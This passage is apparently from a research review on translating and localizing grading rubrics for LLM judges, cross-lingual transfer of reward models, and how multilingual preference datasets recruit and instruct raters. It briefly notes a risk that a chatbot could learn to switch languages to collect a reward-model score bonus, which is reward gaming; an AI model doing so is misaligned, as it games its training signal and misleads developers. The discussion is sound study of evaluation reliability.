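Individual verdicts were much less stable than the rankings, so a developer who looked only at the rankings might decide that translation was good enough. In 44 cases, the conversation was identical in both versions, so the judge could grade the same answers under each rubric. It changed its verdict on 17.7% of the criteria whose text differed. Some of this is noise, because the judge also changed 7.3% of its verdicts when it graded identical criteria twice.

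| Difference between the two versions of a criterion | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3% |
| A new translation with the same substance | 10.7% |
| Edited terms, or a specialist's own text | 17.8% to 19.1% |
| Content reworked for Japan | 25.5% |
| Changes from the final review | 28.3% |

Rewording the rubric alone changed few verdicts beyond the noise, but adapting its content to Japan changed many more. The adaptation also removed some undeserved penalties. Among the negative-point criteria that the physicians had adapted, the share that the judge counted against an answer fell by about seven percentage points.

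One criterion shows how so many verdicts can change while the rankings barely move. In a consultation about acute chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, an answer earns nine points for telling the user which number to call for an ambulance. None of the 54 answers met the translated criterion, which required the Brazilian numbers, but 48 met the localized one, which required 119, the Japanese number. Under the translated rubric, all 18 models missed the same nine points, which lowered their scores but didn't change their relative positions.

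The translation of this criterion was accurate. The criterion is wrong because of the country where the user lives, whatever language they write in, so leaving it in Portuguese or translating it into English would not have helped. A Japanese speaker having chest pain in São Paulo would still need the Brazilian number.

The stable rankings are less reassuring for preference labels, because each label depends on a single comparison. If two answers both tell a Japanese user to call 119, both fail the translated criterion, so it doesn't affect the choice. But if only one of them gives the number, it scores nine points higher under the localized rubric, while the two score the same under the translated one. An answer that gave the Brazilian number would win under the translated rubric, and reinforcement learning could teach a chatbot to give that number to people in Japan.

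Some verdicts changed because Hisada and colleagues also repaired faults in the English originals, not because of differences between countries. One criterion deducted eight points for telling the user what to do while waiting for an ambulance, which is good advice. Another rubric both rewarded and penalized the suggestion that a patient with postpartum depression might skip or split doses of an antidepressant. Of the 67 items that the reviewers flagged, about a third had problems from the original, about 18 from the model's localization and only about five from translation. But the specialists had already edited the text by then, so they may have removed some translation errors.

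GPT-5.5 also wrote both wordings behind the 10.7% figure. The small effect shows that two competent translations by the same model are nearly interchangeable, but a translation by a weaker translator could have a larger effect.

Medicine may also make foreign assumptions unusually easy to find. About 39% of the criteria on completeness and 36% of those on accuracy received changes specific to Japan, compared with about 11% (8 of 75) of those on communication. Standards of good communication may carry over well between countries, or the reviewers, who were physicians, may have paid more attention to drugs and guidelines than to manners. A foreign assumption would be harder to notice in a criterion about how bluntly to turn down a manager, because it contains no concrete detail to check, such as a telephone number.

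### Japanese answers under English criteria

In an earlier project, *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) translated all 5,000 HealthBench conversations into Japanese but left the grading criteria in English. GPT-4.1 answered in Japanese and then graded its own answers against the English criteria. The answers scored 0.446, compared with the 0.479 that OpenAI had reported for the original benchmark. The score for following instructions fell the most, from 0.631 to 0.395.

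The researchers attribute the drop mainly to a mismatch between Japanese answers and English criteria, but GPT-4.1 may have written worse answers in Japanese. Grading the same answers under Japanese criteria would have helped distinguish between the two explanations.

The main example is also open to question. A user newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes asked what to eat, and GPT-4.1 suggested foods including tofu and natto, which are common sources of protein in Japan. The answer failed a criterion that listed tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. The criterion also required the answer to recommend more protein to help the user feel full, and the judge noted that this advice was missing. An American answer with the same omission should have failed too, so the failure may not have been a penalty for suggesting Japanese foods.

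Some criteria were unsuitable for Japan. One concerned how long a patient could use clobetasol, a strong steroid, without a doctor's supervision, but the drug is prescription-only in Japan. A language model classified 82% of the conversations as usable in Japan without changes, but only 39% of the rubric criteria.

The second figure probably exaggerates how many individual criteria need work. The counts behind it add up to 5,000, the number of conversations, so the model seems to have given one label to each conversation's whole set of criteria. A single unsuitable criterion could then have marked an entire set. With 13 criteria per conversation, which is about the average in the later 79-case adaptation, this could happen to 61% of sets even if only 7% of criteria needed changes:

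1 − 0.93¹³ = 0.61

The 7% figure is based on the assumption that unsuitable criteria are scattered at random, and the true share is higher if they cluster in certain conversations. In the later project, Hisada and colleagues made Japan-specific changes to about a third of the criteria, but they had chosen many of the cases because they seemed likely to need such changes.

### English or translated rubrics for LLM judges

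Once a criterion fits the country, a developer still has to choose its language. For example, an instruction to reward answers that mention 119 can be written in English or Japanese. Zubiaga and colleagues gave some LLM judges prompts translated entirely into Spanish or Basque, and gave others prompts in which only the question and answer were translated and the rest, including the rubric, was in English. On the RECON benchmark, the judges' scores were closer to the reference scores when the rubrics were in English, even if the judges had been trained on translated ones.

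The correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 mentioned earlier come from a narrower comparison in which every judge read English rubrics during the test. Judges trained on translated rubrics therefore had to switch languages, which could have lowered their correlation even if the translations were just as good.

The reference scores may favor English. For RECON, GPT-4o wrote an English rubric for each of 500 questions, then wrote answers intended to earn particular scores from 1 to 5. The "correct" score for an answer is therefore the score it was written to earn under the English rubric. A judge given this rubric has the exact text that shaped the answer, while a translation can at best convey the same information.

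Human scores provide a partial test of this explanation. Zubiaga and colleagues also used FLASK, a benchmark of 2,000 examples, each scored by three people. Most combinations of English and translated rubrics produced similar correlations on FLASK, but judges trained with English rubrics were further from the human scores, largely because they gave too many 1s and 5s. When the test rubrics were in English, the mean squared error was 4.42 for these judges, compared with 2.96 for judges trained with translated rubrics.

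The English advantage disappears on FLASK, which fits the suspicion about RECON but does not confirm it. FLASK's human scores are also for English answers under English criteria, so one might expect it to favor English rubrics too. The judges also performed poorly on FLASK in every condition, which may have hidden a real difference.

Bad translation probably doesn't explain why English rubrics did better on RECON. When professional translators corrected the machine translations, the judges' scores changed detectably in only one of 12 comparisons, which could easily be chance. More likely, the judges understood English better. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained judges on data in 72 languages and found that English rubrics still worked best, with translated ones close behind. Larger models handled rubrics in other languages better, so the advantage of English may shrink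 as judges improve.

Comparing English instructions only with translated ones can also make English look like the best choice when it isn't. Enomoto and colleagues added a third option, instructions written separately in each language, and tested three small models from 2024. On a task that required replacing a difficult word with a simpler one, Mistral NeMo got 52.8% right with the separately written instructions, 48.7% with English ones and 46.1% with machine translations.

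English instructions worked best for reading comprehension, even compared with instructions written in the local language. When the models classified reviews as positive or negative, instructions usually worked best in the same language as the labels. These results suggest that no one language is best for every task, though none of the tasks involved rating a chatbot's response.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) limited their tests in *Judging the Judges* to English after exploratory checks in which translating HealthBench rubrics into Spanish raised the average grade of Spanish answers. They give no figures for the increase. The Spanish rubrics might have helped the judge recognize good answers, or they might have made it more lenient with all answers, so the higher average does not show that the grades became more accurate.

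Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, found that translating the instructions and rubric can raise or lower scores, depending on the model doing the scoring. They had four language models score the same texts on a five-point scale, with the instructions and rubric either in English or in the language of the text. With the translated versions, Gemma 3 scored the texts 0.83 points higher on average, Aya Expanse scored them 0.32 points lower, and two versions of Qwen 2.5 scored them slightly lower.

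The two models' agreement with human raters also moved in opposite directions. On human-rated translations, mostly involving African languages, the correlation between Gemma's scores and the human scores rose from 0.41 with English instructions to 0.46 with translated ones, while Aya's fell from 0.33 to 0.22. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated prompts, so errors in the prompts may have contributed to Aya's decline. But Gemma's correlation rose with the same prompts, so errors alone can't explain why the models differed.

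### What LLM judges can show about people

If the same translation raises one model's scores and lowers another's, a developer can't use either model to predict how a Korean rater would respond to Korean guidelines. Mehrabi and colleagues suspect that Aya's multilingual training made the translated prompts disruptive, an effect with no obvious counterpart in a person who grew up speaking Korean.

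Experiments with LLM judges are more useful for finding faults in the rubric itself than for estimating how those faults affect human labels. The Brazilian ambulance number would be wrong for a Japanese patient whoever applied the criterion, but people might be less likely to follow it. A Japanese physician would probably recognize the mistake and either give credit for 119 or ask the project manager what to do. The judge's score of 0 out of 54 may therefore exaggerate the effect on human labels, especially when raters know the subject and can report problems. A rater who is rushed or afraid of failing an audit might still apply the criterion as written.

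A developer could therefore use an LLM judge to decide which criteria people should examine. The judge would score the same responses under the English and Korean rubrics, and bilingual reviewers would look at the criteria whose verdicts often changed. The scoring would be cheap, since one of the judges that Hisada and colleagues used cost less than a tenth of a cent per verdict. But the comparison would miss a foreign assumption that appeared in both versions, because the judge would apply the same faulty standard each time.

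A developer would need many verdicts to find out how translation affects human raters. In the Japanese project, pairs of physicians reading the same Japanese criteria agreed on only 75.6% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51. With that much disagreement, a small study could easily miss a shift of three or four percentage points from a change in wording.

### How survey researchers translate questionnaires

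Survey researchers have long faced a similar problem, because they can't compare countries if a question means something different in each one. The European Social Survey and other large projects use a team procedure called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). Two translators separately translate the same text, then go through their drafts line by line with a reviewer who understands questionnaire design. An adjudicator makes the final decisions. A small group of people then tries out the questions, often explaining how they understood them, and the team revises any wording that caused confusion. The team also records its choices and the reasons for them.

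For a rubric, two separate drafts help mainly by exposing words with no exact equivalent. If one translator renders "friendly" as *chinjeolhan* and the other as *chingeunhan*, the team can ask whoever wrote the English text which sense they meant. With only one translator, the rest of the team might not realize there was a choice. In the pretest, a few Korean raters could judge sample responses and explain their decisions, which would show whether they understood the criteria as intended.

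Many projects rely instead on back-translation, in which a second translator puts the translation back into the original language and someone compares the result with the original. A manager who can't read Korean can catch omissions this way, such as a missing number. But matching English texts don't prove that the Korean is right. If the first translator renders "direct" as *jikseoljeok*, which describes blunt or outspoken speech, the second could reasonably translate it back as "direct", which would hide the change in meaning.

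Back-translation can also hide awkward phrasing, because a skilled translator tends to smooth it out. Nor does it reveal a criterion that assumes the wrong country, since a Brazilian telephone number comes back unchanged. Zubiaga and colleagues back-translated their version of FLASK and found a close match with the original English. That makes major omissions unlikely, but it is weak evidence that the Spanish and Basque rubrics set the same standard.

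Hisada and colleagues drew on guidelines for adapting medical questionnaires, under which experts check that each concept still applies in the new country. Their project resembles TRAPD in that physicians reviewed the text, a group settled disagreements, and the published data include the intermediate versions and the reasons for changes. The reviewers also used the criteria to grade a real answer as they read, which served as a kind of pretest. The main difference is that each specialist worked from one model's output rather than comparing independent drafts, so they may have missed some ambiguous words.

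Another approach is to write the instructions in each language from a shared list of points instead of translating an English original. Enomoto and colleagues listed what the instructions had to convey, then had GPT-4 write a version in each language and check that the versions matched. Native speakers then made the wording natural. The researchers had considered letting native speakers write each version from scratch but found that the results differed in content and style. Developers who let local teams write their own guidelines could run into the same problem.

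Careful adaptation takes a lot of expert time. Hisada and colleagues budgeted one hour of physicians' work per consultation, at about 11,000 yen. At that rate, adapting all of HealthBench to one country would take 5,000 hours and cost 55 million yen. Few developers could afford this for rubrics that a language model writes separately for every prompt. Guidelines for human raters, or a shared rubric such as the one in *MENLO*, are more practical to adapt because thousands of labels depend on a single document. Frequent revisions would still cause the delays that worry Meta, but a team with good records could retranslate only the changed lines.

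## Whether reward models carry preferences from one language to another

A developer doesn't need to translate rubrics or hire raters in every language if a reward model trained on labels in one language works in the others. Suppose the labels are in English and the chatbot has to answer in Korean. The developer starts with a language model that can process both languages and trains it on the English labels to make a reward model. The reward model then scores Korean responses to Korean prompts without training on any Korean labels. The developer can use these scores to pick the best of several drafts, build pairs for DPO or guide reinforcement learning.

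The main alternative is to translate the training data. The developer machine-translates the English prompts and responses, keeps the original labels and trains a Korean reward model on the result. With either method, every preference comes from raters who judged English text.

### The first tests

Wu and colleagues tested direct transfer in 2024 with models that are now long out of date. They used summaries in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and chatbot dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. In each language, they took a model that could already do the task and tried to improve its output with a reward model trained in the same language or another. They measured the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the new output to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement.

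Human evaluators, who described themselves as native or advanced speakers, judged only the English and Spanish outputs. When the reward model came from another language, they preferred the improved output in 52% to 71% of cases. The 71% is a single result from 100 English dialogues chosen by a Spanish reward model. Developers would more often want the reverse, but when an English reward model chose Spanish dialogues, evaluators preferred them only 52.0% of the time. The margin of error with 100 comparisons is about ten points either way, so there may have been no improvement. A Spanish reward model reached only 56.4% on the same task, which suggests that the change of language was not the main problem.

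Summaries gave better results. When the system picked the best of several Spanish drafts, the English reward model had a win rate of 67.4% and the Spanish one 69.0%. With reinforcement learning, the English model had the higher win rate, 65.9% against 62.7%.

For the other languages, Wu and colleagues used LLM judges, mainly Google's PaLM-2-L. Across all 30 pairings of different languages, direct transfer averaged a 58.8% win rate for summaries, compared with 57.5% for reward models trained on translated labels. Errors by the translation system could explain this small gap. Direct transfer also takes less work, because one reward model can serve every language.

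The English reward model even beat each language's own reward model, as the first two columns of figures show. The other two columns show how often each reward model correctly predicted whether human raters called a summary good.

| Language of the summaries | Win rate, own-language reward model | Win rate, English reward model | Human ratings predicted, own-language | Human ratings predicted, English |
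|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3% | 56.4% | 71.0% | 62.2% |
| Spanish | 62.4% | 66.1% | 72.3% | 67.9% |
| Russian | 63.6% | 70.7% | 65.7% | 66.3% |
| Turkish | 60.4% | 67.2% | 73.2% | 66.5% |
| Vietnamese | 58.0% | 63.1% | 71.3% | 70.8% |

The German reward model predicted the ratings of German summaries much better than the English one, yet PaLM-2-L preferred the summaries that the English one selected. The same happened in Spanish and Turkish. PaLM-2-L's judgments may have been closer to those of the English raters. If so, the win rates overstate how well English labels work for German readers.

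### Why a reward model from another language might do better

Wu and colleagues' explanation, that a reward model overrates certain words in its own language, could also account for this mismatch. This bias does little harm when a Turkish reward model scores ordinary summaries. But when a system picks the highest-scoring of 64 drafts, it will tend to pick the one that uses those words most. An English reward model without this bias could therefore predict the Turkish ratings less well and still select better summaries.

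To test this, they tried to predict each reward model's scores using only the words in a summary, ignoring their order. On average, the predictions explained 65% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.65) when a reward model scored summaries in its own language and 63% when it scored them in another.

The difference is in the expected direction but seems far too small to explain why the English reward model beat the Turkish one by almost seven points. The measure is also crude, because good summaries mention the right people and events, so an accurate reward model's scores would also be partly predictable from words.

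The English reward model was also trained on more data, about 14,000 rated summaries compared with 7,700 to 8,700 for each of the other languages. Wu and colleagues found that the overall ranking of source languages did not follow the amount of data, but they suggest that English may have had more and better annotators.

For dialogue, much of what transferred may have been a preference about length. A rule based only on which response was longer matched people's choices in 68.1% of the Spanish comparisons, while the English reward model matched 68.4% and the Spanish one 67.8%. The reward models did more than measure length, since they agreed with the length rule on only 72.6% of comparisons. Even so, if second-language raters favor long answers because length is easy to judge, a reward model trained on their English labels could favor long answers in Korean as well.

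### Translated labels and larger benchmarks

Hong, Lee and colleagues made a stronger case for English labels in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They machine-translated 86,000 comparisons from five English datasets into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained small Llama and Qwen reward models on either the English originals or one of the translations. They tested the models on a translated version of RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the response already labeled as better.

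The reward models trained on English had higher average accuracy than those trained on translations in all four languages, by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points. But in Korean and Chinese, the advantage depended heavily on the type of task. The table gives the English-trained model's accuracy minus the translation-trained model's, in percentage points.

| Language and model family | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
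|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, Llama | +0.2 | +0.6 | +3.4 | +12.9 |
| Korean, Qwen | +2.3 | −1.6 | +4.5 | +12.2 |
| Chinese, Llama | −14.0 | +4.1 | +1.4 | +26.7 |
| Chinese, Qwen | −11.1 | +3.1 | +2.5 | +16.9 |

Most of the gain came from reasoning, which covers mathematics and programming. For chat, the category closest to the dinner invitation example, English training made little difference in Korean, and in Chinese it did much worse than translated data.

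Hong and colleagues think that training on English alters a multilingual model less than training on other languages does. They gave each reward model the same passages in five languages and compared its internal representations of them. Training on English kept these representations closest to the original model's, while training on Korean made them most similar across the five languages. They argue that a reward model needs to keep its representations of different languages distinct to work well across languages and tasks.

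Machine translation could also have made the Korean data worse in other ways. Nobody labeled Korean responses for this experiment, so it compares two versions of the same preferences and can't show whether labels from Korean raters would have worked better than either.

In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues used the reward models to choose training pairs for a chatbot. The chatbot did at least as well in each language with the English reward model as with the one trained on translations. An LLM judge made these comparisons too.

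*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) extended RewardBench to 23 languages using Google Translate, followed by human checks and filtering. The 25 models tested generally performed worse outside English. Language models prompted to act as judges lost about 3% on average. Reward models trained to output a score lost more than 8%, and the worst lost more than 13%.

Chat was again a weak point. URM Llama 3.1 8B, one of the best trained reward models, lost 20.8 points on chat but only 6.6 on reasoning. Reward models' choices also differed from their choices in English most often on chat, and less often on safety and reasoning, where the labels have a more objective basis. Some of the loss came from the translations, since a better translation system raised scores by one to three points.

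Newer models have reduced these losses. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reran the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of M-RewardBench. GPT-4o scored 80.3%, and the more recent Qwen3-235B scored 92.3%. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott found that an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, also beat the models tested in the original benchmark.

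Training on many languages has helped too. Anugraha and colleagues report that their judges outperformed a general model up to nine times their size. In a study with 20 annotators, people preferred the judges' reasoning even in some languages missing from the training data. Whitehouse and colleagues found that judges trained on *MENLO* could serve as reward models but still differed from human raters.

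### When the same answer gets a different score

A reward model can rank responses correctly in every language and still give higher scores in one language than in another. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models and four LLM judges the same material from RewardBench in 23 languages. The judges' average scores differed between languages by about half a point on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew received some of the highest scores, and English, French and Italian some of the lowest. In general, the less text a language has on the web, the higher its scores.

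These shifts matter most when a developer accepts every response above a fixed score. One reward model, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, scored the better response higher in 93% of English safety comparisons and 87% of Ukrainian ones. But 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed the same cutoff. One response went along with the premise of a question about why free speech leads to hate speech. It scored −4.51 in English and failed, but its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed.

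Part of this may be due to translation. Zhou and colleagues describe the texts as professionally translated, while Gureja and colleagues report using Google Translate. But translation errors would be more likely to lower scores than raise them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that greater uncertainty about what good writing looks like leads models to give higher scores. Models did give higher scores in languages they predicted less well. Within a single language, though, chat responses that were harder to predict tended to score lower, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation.

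Transfer through DPO avoids much of the problem because a constant bonus for Korean cancels out. But the bonus varies somewhat by item. After Zhou and colleagues removed each language's average, 18.8% of the remaining variation in scores depended on the combination of language and item, and some of that could change which response scores higher.

A chatbot could also learn to switch languages to get the bonus. Zhou and colleagues raise this risk for reinforcement learning but do not test it. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott trained a chatbot on DPO pairs in which the preferred response was in a different language from the prompt, and it lost up to 4.7 points in French.

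Changing the language can alter comparisons as well as scores. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) used 419 pairs of responses in which one response objectively followed the instructions better. Four LLM judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared each pair in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts changed when the language changed.

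Many of these changes canceled out. DeepSeek's figures imply that about seven of every 100 verdicts went from right to wrong in Chinese and four went from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only three points. Some verdicts might have changed on a second reading in English too, as 7.3% did when Hisada and colleagues had a judge apply identical criteria twice. The judges showed no general preference for English. When they compared an English answer with its Chinese translation, they usually called a tie, and when they didn't, they chose the Chinese version more often.

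GPT-4.1 mini produced the translations and might have corrected a mistake that was meant to make one response worse. Yin told it to keep every error and reran the analysis without 19 suspicious items. The share of changed verdicts was still between 9.1% and 13.8%.

Newer judges can be much more consistent across languages. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) asked three models whether proposed answers to exam questions were correct, using the same questions in 23 languages. GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time, compared with 85.7% for Qwen3.8-27B and 93.4% for Jev, a cheaper model that outputs only the probability of each possible verdict.

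Averages like these can hide problems in individual languages. Jev matched its English verdicts only 77.5% of the time in Yoruba. In languages with little training data, it erred mostly by accepting incorrect answers that it had rejected in English, which resembles the leniency that Zhou and colleagues found. Qwen instead rejected more correct answers.

Developers can also train judges to be more consistent across languages. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) describes a method that did this and also raised the judges' accuracy, with gains for models from several families. This is an improvement for exam questions, because a correct answer remains correct in translation. But how bluntly to refuse a manager may differ by language, so a judge that gives the same verdict in every language could be consistently wrong for Korean users.

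### Shared standards and different tastes

Successful transfer shows that some notion of quality carries over between languages, but not that the people who labeled the English responses want the same things as Korean users. The two are easy to confuse because most comparisons involve faults that everyone dislikes, such as false claims or missing steps.

Suppose there are 100 comparisons between Korean responses. In 90 of them, English-speaking and Korean raters would prefer the same response. In the other ten, the choice depends on tone, and the two groups would prefer opposite responses. A reward model trained on many English labels matches the English-speaking raters on 80% of the 90 and 80% of the ten. Another model, trained on fewer labels from Korean raters, matches the Korean raters on 75% of each set.

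| Test | English-trained reward model | Korean-trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 comparisons, labels carried over from English | 80% | 70% |
| All 100 comparisons, Korean raters' labels | 74% | 75% |
| The ten about tone, Korean raters' labels | 20% | 75% |

On a translated benchmark, which keeps the English labels, the English-trained reward model appears ten points better than the other. With Korean labels, the two would be almost level. The English-trained model gets most of the ten comparisons about tone wrong, but this would be visible only if those comparisons were tested separately.

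The tests by Hong and colleagues and by Gureja and colleagues are of the first kind. Gureja and colleagues did ask native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between responses from a sample of their benchmark. These speakers agreed with 80% to 87% of the original labels at first, and with 94% to 98% after filtering and corrections.

Most of the disagreements concerned safety. The native speakers had chosen a helpful but harmful response over a refusal. Gureja and colleagues treated this as a mistake, discussed it with them and updated the labels. That makes sense if the benchmark is meant to test a fixed safety standard, which corresponds to what Coyne calls extension. The same procedure could remove differences that a developer needs to know about if it were applied to politeness. Gureja and colleagues also found cases where the preferred response changed with the language,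 and they acknowledge that their benchmark does not test cultural preferences.

The dialogue data that Wu and colleagues used allows a fairer test, because people rated the Spanish responses directly. The English and Spanish reward models predicted those ratings about equally well, at 68.4% and 67.8%. This is evidence that English labels can substitute for Spanish ones in ordinary conversation. But it is weak evidence about tone, because the result covers all kinds of dialogue and the rule based on length did just as well.

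### Tests on tone, values and culture

The *MENLO* data comes closer to what is needed, since local raters judged whether responses suited speakers of their own language variety. Liu, Fan and Fu tested their three judges on 5,166 pairs from it, leaving out pairs that the raters had scored equally. Jev and Qwen chose the response with the higher human rating about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-6.1, which was the steadiest judge of exam answers across languages, did so 72% of the time.

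The two results are not directly comparable. Human raters disagree about style, so no judge could reach 100%, and some of the pairs were probably close. The figures also combine several qualities, including cultural relevance and factual accuracy about the user's region. Still, GPT-6.1 clearly did not predict local preferences reliably, despite its consistency on exam questions.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues built the Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark (CARB), which covers ten cultures and tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four responses. Reward models did best on safety questions and worst on questions about values, which came from the World Values Survey. Performance on the values questions also varied a lot between cultures.

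They also trained chatbots with 17 reward models and tested the chatbots on cultural tasks. The reward models' scores on M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the chatbots' results, while their CARB scores explained more than 60%. A developer who chose a reward model by its M-RewardBench score would therefore have learned little about how well the chatbot would do on cultural tasks.

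Zhang, Chen and colleagues retrained one reward model on a mixture of data that included multilingual and cultural preferences. Its CARB score rose from 54.6% to 75.5%, but its score on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of M-RewardBench rose only from 77.8% to 79.2%. The researchers had prepared part of the training data themselves, and that part may have resembled CARB.

However, language models wrote CARB's responses, using reference material about the right culture for the "best" ones and about the wrong culture for the worse ones. Human annotators then checked a sample and mostly agreed, but the labels did not come from native speakers' free choices. The benchmark can therefore test whether a reward model knows which customs belong to which country, but not whether it can tell which of two equally well-informed refusals a Korean manager would find more polite.

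*CARE* contains native speakers' ratings of answers to questions about social norms and opinions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Training chatbots directly on these ratings improved their answers about culture more than training on general preference datasets 3 to 17 times larger, including English datasets translated into the same languages. One chatbot, Gemma2-9B, rose from 5.33 to 5.84 out of 10 on Arabic culture, but only from 5.67 to 5.80 on Japanese social norms.

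These gains favor local data, but they might have come from the questions rather than from the people who rated the answers. The *CARE* questions were about culture, while the general datasets mostly covered other subjects. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to have English-speaking raters judge translations of the same responses, then train a reward model on each group's labels. Native speakers who had labeled neither set could then test both models on new comparisons about tone.

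An LLM judge would be a poor substitute for those native speakers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared several judges' verdicts on responses to prompts about violence. The judges agreed well on whether a response was a refusal, but their agreement on cultural sensitivity was close to chance in every language tested. At least some of the judges must have been wrong, and nobody could tell which from the verdicts alone.

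A developer with a small budget for native raters could use the reward model's confidence to choose which comparisons to send them. When Liu, Fan and Fu kept only the *MENLO* comparisons on which Jev was at least 90% confident, 53% of the pairs remained, and Jev's accuracy rose from about 75% to 84%. Native raters could label the rest. They should also check a random sample of the confident verdicts, because a reward model that has learned from English labels to prefer bluntness may prefer the blunt Korean refusal with high confidence.

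## How open multilingual preference datasets instruct and check their raters

A developer that wants labels from native speakers has to find, instruct and check raters in many languages. Two teams have published their labels with a detailed account of how they did this. Wang and colleagues collected 8,063 comparisons in 13 languages for the multilingual part of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, almost a third of them in Chinese. For *MENLO*, Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta collected 6,423 comparisons, spread about evenly over 47 language varieties, including four kinds of English.

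| | *HelpSteer3-Preference*, multilingual part | *MENLO* |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Fluent speakers from the supplier Translated | Native speakers from an outside supplier, plus hired experts |
| Guideline language | English in the published version, with no mention of a translation | Not stated, but the published rubrics are in English |
| Written reasons | 10 to 50 English words | None mentioned |
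| Raters per comparison | 3 to 5 | At least 3 |
| Agreement | Weighted kappa of 0.857 | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 |

The two agreement figures are not comparable. Raters for *MENLO* scored each response from 1 to 5, and alpha measures their agreement on those scores. Wang and colleagues calculated kappa for the strength of preference between two responses, after discarding the scores that differed most from the rest.

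### English in the guidelines

The raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* needed to read and write English. They had to explain their preferences in complete sentences with no grammar or spelling mistakes, and start each explanation with a set phrase saying which response was better and by how much. The set phrase makes the task easier for someone writing in a second language. If the supplier enforced the ban on mistakes, it might exclude a rater who judges Korean well but writes English poorly.

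One scoring rule also assumed that users know English. Raters had to lower the clarity score of a response in the wrong language according to how much this would inconvenience the user. An English answer to a Chinese prompt lost two points, while a Japanese answer lost four, because raters had to assume that "the user is fluent in English". A rater in China who knows many people who can't read English might otherwise have deducted four points for both, and translating the guidelines into Chinese would not have changed the rule.

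Before they could start rating, *MENLO* raters had to pass practice tests on fluency, tone, localized tone (whether a response suits the local culture) and localized factuality. The tests all used English examples, so the raters evidently needed some English. Whitehouse and colleagues do not say whether the raters read the rubrics in English.

If the rubrics were also in English, their wording would have been challenging for second-language raters. An answer with a middling score for tone "feels dry", and someone who learned English at school may not know that "dry" can mean dull. A poor answer about local facts may seem "tone-deaf", and a response has to avoid "preachy" language to score well for fairness.

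How a rater understands a single word like this can decide a comparison. In one Danish example, a user asks how to read tiny writing on their wrist during an exam. One response refuses, explains why cheating is wrong and offers help with studying. The other gives tips, such as practicing reading the notes quickly. The refusal scored 2 out of 5 and the tips scored 4. The example appears to come from the comparisons on fair tone, so the refusal probably scored lower for being preachy. A rater who took "preachy" to mean religious would have no reason to mark it down.

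Whitehouse and colleagues' rubrics divide each quality into parts and mark each level with ticks, crosses and question marks, which might help second-language raters. De Langhe and colleagues found that simple visual cues could remove the effect of language on emotional scales. But their cues showed how intense each point on the scale was meant to be, while a tick shows only that a response did well.

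English also shaped the prompts in *MENLO*. The team wrote templates in English, and native speakers translated them and filled in local details. In one template, the user wants to know how to politely request a second helping at a friend's family gathering in a given country. This method keeps the prompts similar across languages, but English-language writers came up with every situation. A Korean writer might have asked how to refuse the second helping. Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written separately in each language would better reflect how people there talk, but say they chose to put their resources into native raters.

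### Fluent raters and local raters

Wang and colleagues required raters for the multilingual part to be fluent in the language they worked on. Raters did not need to have grown up with it or to live where people speak it. About 5% of these raters were in France and 2% were in Benin, where French is the official language but most people grow up speaking another one. If the raters in Benin worked on French, some of them may have used a second language for the responses as well as the guidelines, and their labels would be in the same data as those from raters in France.

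*MENLO* had stricter rules. Whenever possible, its supplier recruited raters from places where the language is commonly used. It also verified their identity and location and required a certificate of fluency. The team hired an expert for each of 43 languages after a 30-minute interview in that language. These experts attended live training and could ask questions at two or three sessions a week. They also scored some of the same responses as the supplier's raters so that the team could look for systematic errors.

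The number of people who took part is unclear. The paper gives a total of 1,934 raters, but this is the sum of the figures for the four qualities and probably counts many people more than once. A poster by Whitehouse and colleagues gives the number as more than 450.

The practice tests may have taught raters to score as the researchers did, as well as removing careless raters. The researchers had scored the English examples themselves, and raters needed to match 80% of those scores or go through more training. A Korean rater who found a chatty American answer too informal could fail for that reason, then learn to score it as the researchers did before judging anything in Korean. In Coyne's terms, this is good preparation for raters who extend the designers' judgments, but less suitable for raters who are there to report what Koreans like, because some of them may have learned to set those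 preferences aside.

### Why the multilingual labels are milder

In the multilingual part of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the final labels cluster around a tie, while raters in the other three parts most often called one response "better". Working from English guidelines could have made the multilingual raters more cautious, as Harzing's research on questionnaires would suggest. Wang and colleagues propose two other explanations. The multilingual raters came from a different supplier, which may have trained them to give less emphatic ratings. The prompts may also have been easier, so that both responses were about equally good.

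| Part of the dataset | Supplier | Source of prompts | Most common labels | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | WildChat | Clear preference | 0.896 |
| Science | Scale AI | WildChat | Clear preference | 0.894 |
| Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Clear preference | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near a tie | 0.857 |

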